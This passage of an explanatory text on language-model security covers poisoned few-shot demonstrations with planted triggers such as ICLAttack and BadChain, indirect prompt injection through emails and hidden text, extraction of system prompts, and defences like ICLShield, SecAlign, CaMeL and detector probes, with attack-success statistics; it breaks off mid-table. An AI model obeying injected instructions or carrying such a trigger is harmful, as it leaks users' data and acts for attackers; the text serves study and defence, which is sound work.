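An operator with a few dozen labelled examples can put them in the prompt without training anything. This removes the risk of a malicious adapter, but it is safe only if the examples can be trusted.

### How strangers' examples get into a prompt

Suppose the ticket website copies its prompt from a public library of templates. The template may come with demonstrations that its writer chose. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives shared templates and software agents as cases where users may not fully control the examples.

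Many applications choose demonstrations automatically. For each new review, a search program finds similar reviews in a labelled collection and adds them to the prompt. If the website adds visitors' reviews to that collection, with their star ratings as labels, any visitor can write a future demonstration. Visitors can also submit false corrections that the website saves as examples. An assistant that reuses past conversations in later prompts has a similar weakness, and a single bad example can keep reappearing in its prompts.

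The weights don't change, so there is no file to scan for a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that traditional defences may work poorly for this reason. But the poisoning is easier to undo than a backdoor in the weights, because the operator only has to delete the bad examples.

### Examples that make the model worse at its task

Some poisoned demonstrations lower accuracy on every input, with no trigger. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, changed at most five words or characters in each example, or added up to five tokens at the end, and left the labels alone. They chose the changes by looking at the vector that each layer computes for the last token of the prompt, since earlier research suggested that these vectors represent the task. If *h* is the vector for the original example in one layer and *h*′ the vector for the altered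 one, the program tried to maximise

*D* = min over layers of ‖*h*/‖*h*‖ − *h*′/‖*h*′‖‖.

Taking the minimum forces a change in every layer. In a preliminary test, noise in all layers did more damage than noise in one.

The table shows accuracy on SST-2 with five demonstrations drawn from a collection in which every example had been altered. The models tested are long out of date.

| Model | Original examples | Random labels | Words replaced | Characters replaced | Tokens added |
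|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

Random labels did little harm, as Min and colleagues had found, but the calculated changes did a great deal of harm. Llama scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was either reversing the labels or writing something that wasn't a label, and accuracy alone can't show which. The attack was weaker on the GPT models, partly because He and colleagues couldn't access those models' internal vectors and reused the examples made for Llama.

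An attacker will rarely control the whole collection. When He and colleagues altered 10% of it, Llama's accuracy fell by more than 7%, and when they altered 20%, it fell by 15%. A prompt with five randomly drawn demonstrations has a 41% chance of including at least one altered example when 10% of the collection is altered, and a 67% chance when 20% is.

Having GPT-4 paraphrase the examples brought accuracy back to 80.2% when the attack added tokens, but only to 52.1% when it replaced words with synonyms. Paraphrasing tends to drop meaningless tokens, but it is less likely to remove a synonym because the synonym looks like part of the sentence.

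An attacker may only need to reorder the examples, without altering them. *Simple Permutations Can Fool LLaMA* reports success rates of nearly 100% from putting ordinary examples in a harmful order.

### Examples that plant a trigger

An operator who tests the prompt will notice if accuracy falls sharply, but probably won't notice a backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICLAttack, which adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative demonstrations and leaves their labels correct. If a positive review then ends with the same sentence, the model tends to label it negative.

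Earlier experiments usually changed the labels too. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one from 2023 in which researchers put a trigger in either 8 or all 16 of the demonstrations and gave them the attacker's label.

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 1.3 to 180 billion weights on film reviews, offensive messages and news topics. Across the three tasks, the attack's average success rate on OPT models was 95.0%, with little change in accuracy on clean text. On film reviews, the rate stayed above 90% once more than four demonstrations contained the trigger. Success also depended heavily on the trigger's position. With OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger was at the end of each review, 36.2% when it was at the beginning and 19.8% when it was in random places.

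Another version uses the wording around the examples as the trigger, much as ProAttack does in training data. The attacker doesn't need to change the visitor's review but must control the template.

When Ren and colleagues reran ICLAttack, some models had much lower success rates than Zhao and colleagues had reported. The rate for GPT-Neo-2.7B on film reviews was 33.7%, down from 97.9%, and the rate for GPT-J on news topics was 26.3%, down from 94.4%. Other models, such as OPT-6.7B, gave the same result both times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on which demonstrations they use, so their highest rates may not hold for another set.

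The attack hardly worked on the two commercial models that Ren and colleagues tested. It succeeded on 6.9% of film reviews with GPT-3.5 and 7.2% with GPT-4o. Even these figures overstate its effect, because a model can get reviews wrong without a trigger. GPT-3.5 was 95.4% accurate, so it already got about 5% wrong. Both models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

More capable models aren't always safer from these attacks. BadChain attacks demonstrations that include written reasoning by adding a false step whenever the trigger appears. In Ren and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights copied the step in 86.3% of its answers but reached the attacker's intended answer in only 8.3%. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights copied it in 98.3% and reached the intended answer in 69.1%. Llama 3 probably reached the intended answer more often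 because it was better at arithmetic, including the arithmetic in the false step.

These attacks are hard to carry out in practice. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker builds the demonstrations, and the trigger must also appear in a later input. On the ticket website, supplying the trigger is easy because anyone can post a review that contains it. Still, *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need to intervene while the model is in use limits such attacks. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) instead studies backdoors in the model itself, which have to work with whatever reasonable prompt the operator writes.

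### Two explanations for the same examples

Ren and colleagues propose that a model given a poisoned prompt infers both a *task concept*, such as "label the review by its sentiment", and an *attack concept*, such as "if the review mentions a 3D movie, answer negative". The output depends on how much weight the model gives each concept.

Let *R* be the weight of the task concept divided by the weight of the attack concept. If the task concept always gives the right answer to a triggered review and the attack concept always gives the attacker's, then the probability of the attacker's answer is at most

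1/(*R* + 1).

When the two concepts have equal weight, *R* is 1 and the limit is 50%. The defender therefore wants a larger *R*. For a prompt with *m* poisoned and *n* clean examples,

*R* = *R*₀ × *a*ᵐ × *b*ⁿ.

*R*₀ is the ratio before the model sees any examples, and it depends on the task and the attack. The factor *a* is the probability of a poisoned example's label under the task concept, divided by the label's probability under the attack concept. The factor *b* is the same ratio for a clean example. If the poisoned examples are mislabelled, *a* is less than 1 and each one lowers *R*. Each clean example normally raises *R*, because *b* is normally greater than 1.

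Suppose the task concept starts out 50 times as plausible as the attack concept. The prompt has four favourable reviews that contain the trigger and the label "negative". The task concept gives that label a probability of 0.2 and the attack concept gives it 1, so *a* = 0.2. There are also four clean reviews, whose labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so *b* = 1.5. Then

*R* = 50 × 0.2⁴ × 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.41,

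and the limit on the attack is 71%. Adding six more clean reviews multiplies *R* by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which raises it to 4.6 and lowers the limit to 18%. If the six new reviews are better chosen and have *b* = 2, the limit falls to about 4%.

Because every example multiplies the ratio, enough examples can outweigh a strong initial preference. A very large number in a long prompt can even counteract a model's safety training. Anthropic publicised this effect in 2024 and found that further training only delayed it, while classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better.

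The evidence for two separate concepts is weak. Ren and colleagues showed that OPT-1.3B gave similar probabilities whether it received poisoned demonstrations or a written instruction stating the rule, but similar outputs don't prove that the model represents two rules internally.

The formula also fits ICLAttack badly, because the labels in that attack are correct. If the task concept gives each poisoned label a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the original eight-example prompt has an *R* of 166 and a limit of 0.6%, but Zhao and colleagues measured success rates above 90%. The large effect of position suggests that the model may instead copy the label that followed the same trigger sentence earlier, since a trigger at the end of a review is close to the label. The formula ignores order, so it is more useful for suggesting a defence than for predicting how often an attack will work.

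### Adding clean examples as a defence

ICLShield adds clean demonstrations to the suspect prompt. Half are the labelled examples most similar to that prompt, chosen in the hope that they resemble the trigger. The other half are examples whose correct labels the model predicts with high confidence. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or which demonstrations are poisoned.

The table gives results for ICLAttack on film reviews.

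| Model | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ICLShield | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.8% | 30.4% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| OPT-66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Across the open models, ICLShield lowered attack success by an average of about 29 points. Removing unusual words, or translating the text into another language and back, lowered it by only about 3. Randomly chosen clean examples helped much less than selected ones, and the benefit levelled off after about six examples.

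The defence can greatly reduce accuracy. OPT-66B lost 19 points on clean film reviews, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, lost 17 on news topics. Even with the defence in place against BadChain, Llama 3 reached the attacker's answer on 47.5% of the mathematics problems.

ICLShield also requires trustworthy labelled examples. An operator who has them could usually discard the suspect demonstrations and use only the clean ones, so the defence makes most sense when another part of the system supplies demonstrations that the operator can't remove. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes an alternative, UniGuardian, which hides random words in the prompt instead of adding examples. It flags the prompt if the output changes too much, on the theory that a malicious prompt depends heavily on a few words.

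### Retrieved examples and fixed ones

Retrieving similar examples usually improves accuracy, but it lets the input determine which demonstrations the model sees. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared eight retrieved demonstrations with eight random ones, using Llama-2-7B on six classification datasets. Average clean accuracy was 79.9% with random demonstrations and 81.4% to 83.2% with retrieved ones, depending on the search method. The table shows what share of that accuracy each attack removed.

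| What the attacker altered | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The input | 59.0% | 54.1% to 54.9% |
| The text of the demonstrations | 24.1% | 27.7% to 31.5% |
| Their labels, first method | 88.8% | 88.9% to 91.2% |
| Their labels, second method | 59.8% | 53.0% to 56.4% |

Retrieval helped when the attacker altered the input, probably because similar examples make the task clearer. Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval hurts when the attacker alters the demonstrations, because the model relies on them too much. The method in the last row doesn't fit that conclusion, since retrieval was worse on three datasets and better on the other three.

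They also used retrieval as a defence against altered inputs. They added altered versions of the labelled examples to the collection so that the search could find demonstrations resembling an attack. On RTE, the share of accuracy lost fell from 88.2% to 58.5% with one search method and from 74.1% to 63.0% with another. Even in the better case, the model was right on only about 30% of the altered texts, in a task with two possible answers. The added examples were also made with the same attack methods as the test inputs, so a new method might do more damage.

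Retrieval also lets an attacker target particular inputs, an important advantage that these averages leave out. If one review in a collection of 10,000 is poisoned, eight random demonstrations will include it 0.08% of the time. With retrieval, a poisoned review of a particular film is likely to appear when the input is another review of that film, and hardly ever otherwise. He and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attacker alters reviews of one brand. Yu and colleagues contaminated the collection in one test, but they used irrelevant examples, which did little harm, rather than examples written to be retrieved.

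A fixed set of demonstrations that staff have checked avoids this risk and keeps the savings from prompt caching. An operator who needs retrieval can have staff label the examples and can limit how many from one account appear in a prompt. Checking labels alone would not stop ICLAttack, which labels all its examples correctly, so staff also need to look for sentences that keep appearing with one label.

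## Why do prompted systems obey instructions hidden in the text they read?

In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the model direct instructions instead of changing its answers by example, as a poisoned demonstration does. The attacker needs no access to the weights, the training data or the demonstrations.

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise its email. The operator writes an instruction, perhaps adds a few demonstrations, and has a program attach each new message. The program joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the model calculates

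*p*(next token | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

This expression does not record who wrote each token. Chat models receive markers showing where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat the text on either side differently, but does not guarantee that it will.

An operator can set up a new task with a paragraph of text because the model acts on instructions it finds in its input. This also means that the input has no boundary between commands and data. If the model reads a company's email, anyone who writes to the company can add instructions to that input.

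Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so that the database never runs the text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no such separation, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

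A fine-tuned classifier with two labels can at worst return the wrong one, whatever instructions a review contains. This protection comes from the limited output, so an operator can add it to a prompted model by using ordinary software to reject any reply except the two labels. An injection could still cause wrong labels, as it did with GPT-5, but it could not make the website send anyone's data to a stranger.

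### From a false summary to a leaked mailbox

In *direct* injection, the person using the mail assistant types the instruction. For example, an employee might tell it to write an essay instead of summarising mail, or to reveal its prompt. In *indirect* injection, the instruction is in something the assistant reads for the user, so the user can be the victim.

Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. A user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send out all recent internal communications. An attacker can also put such instructions on a public web page, where they could affect any assistant that reads it.

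People may not be able to see the instruction. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) lists ways to hide it, such as white text on a white background, tiny fonts and document metadata, and describes two attempts in court cases. Lawyers in Brazil put a command in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially, but the system flagged and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings that asked any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court didn't use AI to review filings, but he lost the right to file electronically.

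Much the same malicious email could do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the assistant can do. If the assistant can only summarise the email, a successful injection produces a false summary, which might lead the user to trust a fraudulent invoice. If it can search the mailbox, the injection can bring other private messages into the reply. If it can also send email, the assistant can forward those messages to the attacker. Permission to delete files or make payments allows worse harm.

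Smith describes a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that a single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking anything or even opening the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

### Training the model to rank its sources

One family of defences trains the model to treat text differently depending on its source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argue that models are vulnerable because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's prompt. They ranked the sources and automatically generated training examples in which instructions of different rank conflict. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction and ignore the lower one. It can still follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict, so an employee could ask the mail assistant for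 summaries in French.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that this training made GPT-3.5 far more robust, even to types of attack it wasn't trained on, with little loss of ordinary ability. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious, so an email that overrides the developer's safety policy matters more than one that overrides a user's choice of format.

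*StruQ* (2024) puts the operator's instruction and the data in separate fields. Software in front of the model marks the fields with reserved markers. In some training examples, the data field contains an instruction that the correct answer does not follow.

*SecAlign* (2024) gives the model a bad answer as well as a good one. Let *a* be the reply that follows the operator's instruction and *b* the reply that follows the injected one. If *p*₀ is a reply's probability before this training and *p* its current probability, training tries to increase

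*m* = log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)).

Suppose *p*(*a*) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and *p*(*b*) falls from 0.4 to 0.01. Then *m* is about 4.1, and 3.7 of that comes from making the bad reply less likely. StruQ's training directly raises only *p*(*a*). An attacker tries to raise *p*(*b*), so it makes sense to train against the bad reply explicitly.

In the SecAlign paper's experiments, StruQ and SecAlign both stopped simple attacks. Optimised attacks, in which a program keeps changing the injected text to make *b* more likely, succeeded 89% and 97% of the time in two tests on an undefended model. They succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

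*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the published Llama 3 models on more varied tasks and injected instructions, with much less favourable results. Earlier results had put the success rate of GCG, a standard optimised attack, at 4% against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. In the retest, it exceeded 80% against StruQ on both benchmarks and reached 72% against SecAlign on one of them. GCG needs the model's weights, which an attacker emailing a company that uses a hosted model would not have, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

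The retest also found that the StruQ version of Llama was less useful than the ordinary model. It won 36% of head-to-head comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. *StruQ* had reported a minimal loss of usefulness.

Other researchers mark the source of the text inside the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that a word has one vector in an instruction and another in an email. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which keeps the vector's length but changes its direction. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) suggests that a signal given only at the input may have limited effect by the later layers, so it adds the source's rank in those layers too. With both methods, the model still has to learn what the signal means, whereas a database enforces the separation between instructions and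 data.

Most operators can't apply these methods themselves because they rent a model and can't retrain it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that StruQ's markers may not work on a model that wasn't trained on them. Repeating the operator's instruction after the user's message helps a little with direct injection but doesn't address indirect injection. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) found that careful prompt wording and fine-tuning either did little to improve this separation or made models less useful.

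### Detecting injections before or after the model reads them

A detector is a separate classifier, like the filters that Lelle backdoored, that looks for injected instructions in incoming text. It doesn't require retraining the main model, and an operator can update it when new attacks appear.

A small detector may miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle or a role-play that the larger model it protects can work out. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that a detector as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Detectors also raise false alarms. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless emails, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

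Anthropic uses detectors called probes to inspect web pages, files and other material before Claude acts on them. Some products also have an "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get through. The real figure could be higher, because an injection that resembles an ordinary request might also lead to an action that looks ordinary.

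### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A third kind of system design assumes that the model will sometimes obey an injected instruction, and limits the consequences. *CaMeL*, a 2025 design, does this by separating planning from reading.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to find the date of the next board meeting in Anna's latest message and send it to Ben. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the message, extract the date, look up Ben's address and send him the date. A second model reads Anna's message and extracts the date, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks that record against the operator's rules.

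If Anna's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the second model might obey it, but it can only return some text in place of the date, not add a step to the program. The rules could also stop the assistant from using an email address that came from the message itself. This is more precise than restricting which services the assistant can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a system is allowed to send mail, an injection can still leak data in a plausible-looking email.

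CaMeL doesn't stop a false date from reaching Ben or a hidden instruction from distorting a summary. It also makes some useful requests difficult. "Do whatever Anna asks in her message" requires the assistant to take its plan from untrusted text, which CaMeL is meant to prevent. The operator has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a technical weakness. The plans use a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's features make it hard to check a plan before it runs and to give strong guarantees about where data can flow.

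A simpler version of the same idea suits narrow tasks. The model that reads emails can return only a label from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other", and ordinary software decides what to do with that label. The assistant can no longer handle unexpected requests, but an attacker can do little more than cause a wrong label.

### Why tests with fixed attacks are too optimistic

Like AdvGLUE's ready-made texts, a fixed set of known injections can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past many defences that looked effective against fixed attacks.

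Large collections of attacks can also be less varied than they seem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are rewordings of the same trick. A model that has learned to ignore that trick will resist at least 90% of the collection, even if every other attack succeeds. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more collected attacks left agents easier to hijack.

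The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan that can be compared with this formula. A single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. An operator therefore can't use a single-attempt rate to predict how well a system will resist repeated attacks.

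An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and the attacker emails it to 10,000 similar assistants, about 20 will obey it.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode recorded no successes in 720 runs, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

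### Attack rates in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on more than one model. The table shows the chance that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts.

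| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Not stated | 43.9% |

The differences between developers are large, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and this would tend to favour the other companies. The attacks were a fixed set, so their low success rates against Claude don't show how it would do against an attacker who studied the model.

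Anthropic also ran tests with attackers that improve through practice. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. All the figures are for models that reason before answering.

| Test and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
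|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over a third of the scenarios, while the roughly 15 in computer use all came from one. An operator needs both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken, since an attacker who keeps trying could break many of the tasks even when the rate per attempt is low.

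The safeguards were probes in the first two tests and auto mode in the browser test. Auto mode mattered more in the browser test than the choice of model, cutting Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. The zero for Opus 5 is encouraging but doesn't prove the model is immune. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share that attackers could break might be as high as 2.3%.

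Anthropic describes these tests as generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target system is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But in the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models before attacking Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

These results are much better than those from earlier in the year. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model controlled a computer through the screen. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. VentureBeat also reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not break down attack rates by setting or number of attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini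 3 gave only the amount of improvement over earlier models.

Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models in the coding and computer-use tests with adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 was weaker on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it controlled a computer through the screen.

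But Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious computer-use requests from users than Opus 5.5 did. Declining a harmful request and ignoring an instruction from the wrong source are evidently different skills. Many injected instructions, such as to forward an email, would be harmless if they came from the user.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are shares of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. The figures are second-hand, and without the number of attempts they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

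Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested 15 models from five companies with attacks in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations with GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Rates fell for Amazon's Nova models, from 64.9% to 30.9% for Nova Micro. The attacks seem to have come from the user, so the results are better evidence about direct injection than about hidden text in an email.

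### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

The NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. The Record quotes David C., who wrote the warning, calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can remove. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The usual remedies for that problem don't work on language models, so he recommends managing the risk through careful design, which may mean not using a model for some jobs. He also mentions a proposed solution whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

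OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, takes a similar position. Its researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, OWASP again ranked it the most serious risk for applications built on language models, although few incidents have been recorded (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

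The low rates for Opus 5 are consistent with these statements. The NCSC argues that a language model can't guarantee the separation a database can, and a measured rate of zero isn't a guarantee. A sensible operator would assume that the mail assistant will eventually obey a malicious email, and plan for it. The assistant could summarise messages without supervision, but ordinary software would hold any outgoing message to a new address until the user approved it.

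## What do prompts and adapted models leak?

Holding outgoing messages for approval limits what a hijacked assistant can do, but an attacker can also learn private information from ordinary replies. Suppose a clinic adapts a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. It may want to protect the instructions it wrote and the messages it uses as demonstrations or for fine-tuning.

| Secret | What an outsider can observe | Usual measure of leakage |
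|---|---|---|
| Instructions (the *system prompt*) | Replies, or only the actions that result from them | How closely the recovered text matches the original in wording or effect |
| Demonstrations | Replies or labels, sometimes with probabilities | How reliably an attacker can tell whether a given record is in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning records | Replies or labels, and the weights if the clinic publishes its adapter | How reliably an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training set, and whether the model reproduces it |

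*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was used. The attacker already has the record but can still learn something from its use. If all the clinic's examples come from patients with one illness, knowing that a patient's record is among them reveals that patient's diagnosis.

### Recovering the operator's instructions

A model must process its system prompt to follow it, so the model can also repeat or describe the prompt. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a software agent question 41 commercially hosted models, with up to 20 attempts at each. They counted an extraction as successful if the text from different attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, the agent succeeded with every model.

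Agreement between attempts doesn't prove that the text is right, because a model could invent the same plausible instructions each time. About 27% of the models named the wrong developer when describing themselves. The researchers checked one recovered prompt, from part of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, against the text in the published software and found a similarity of 0.94. This shows that the method can recover a real prompt, but the 100% figure doesn't show that it recovered 41 real prompts.

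In tests on four models with known prompts, telling a model to keep its instructions secret reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0%, while describing the known types of attack in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that word overlap is a poor measure of how well an attacker has recovered a system prompt. In one example, the original prompt told an agent to check a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse to do this scored 84 out of 100 on a standard overlap measure, while a version with the right meaning in a different format scored 27. The paper also measures whether the recovered prompt makes the model behave as it does with the original, and how much it helps with a further attack. For example, if a prompt injection succeeds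 20% of the time without the recovered prompt and 35% of the time with it, the gain is 15 percentage points.

An older attack recovered less of the text as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and included tools and safety rules. It also did worse when software showed only the model's final answer. Li and colleagues designed a new attack for these conditions. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, the prompts it recovered were on average 30.5% more useful for further attacks than those recovered by earlier methods. Operators should therefore keep passwords and customers' details out of these prompts.

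### Recognising a demonstration

A model usually gives the right label for an example a higher probability when the prompt already contains that example and its label. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, used this difference to identify demonstrations given to GPT-2. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a random example from the prompt scores higher than a random example that was not in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On film reviews, with four demonstrations in each prompt, the AUC was 0.72.

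Hiding the probabilities doesn't prevent these attacks. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, used only the text of the replies. One of their attacks checks how closely the model continues the opening words of a record. Another, which works even when the service can return only fixed labels, measures how much false evidence it takes to change the model's answer. The model is harder to mislead about a record that appears in the prompt with its correct label. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, this second attack scored over 95% against LLaMA on two datasets and over 60% against GPT-3.5 on one.

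Wen and colleagues assumed that the demonstrations stay the same for every query. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) points out that if the operator picks them at random each time, the record being tested for will rarely be in the prompt. Retrieving examples similar to the query probably removes that protection, because a query that contains the record is likely to retrieve it if it is in the collection.

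The risk also depends on the task. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) measured AUCs of 0.57 to 0.64 on three classification datasets and 0.94 on school mathematics problems. The answer to a problem is probably much easier to predict when it is already in the prompt. The paper's text experiments mainly used the open-weight model Qwen3-4B, and none of these figures covers a commercial model from 2025 or 2026.

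### What fine-tuned models and adapters remember

Fine-tuning can make a model memorise its training records. One way to measure this is to plant an invented secret in the training data and rank it among similar secrets that the model never saw, from most to least likely according to the model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, define the secret's *exposure* among *N* candidates as

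exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂(rank).

With 1,024 candidates, a secret in first place has an exposure of 10, and one halfway down has an exposure of 1.

Several studies found that models memorise much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models trained with LoRA copied almost no training text. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a Llama model with three billion weights memorised less with LoRA at similar accuracy, so the reduction isn't just a result of learning less.

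*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for membership inference. The table shows the share of training records that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, compared with the 1% that guessing would identify.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
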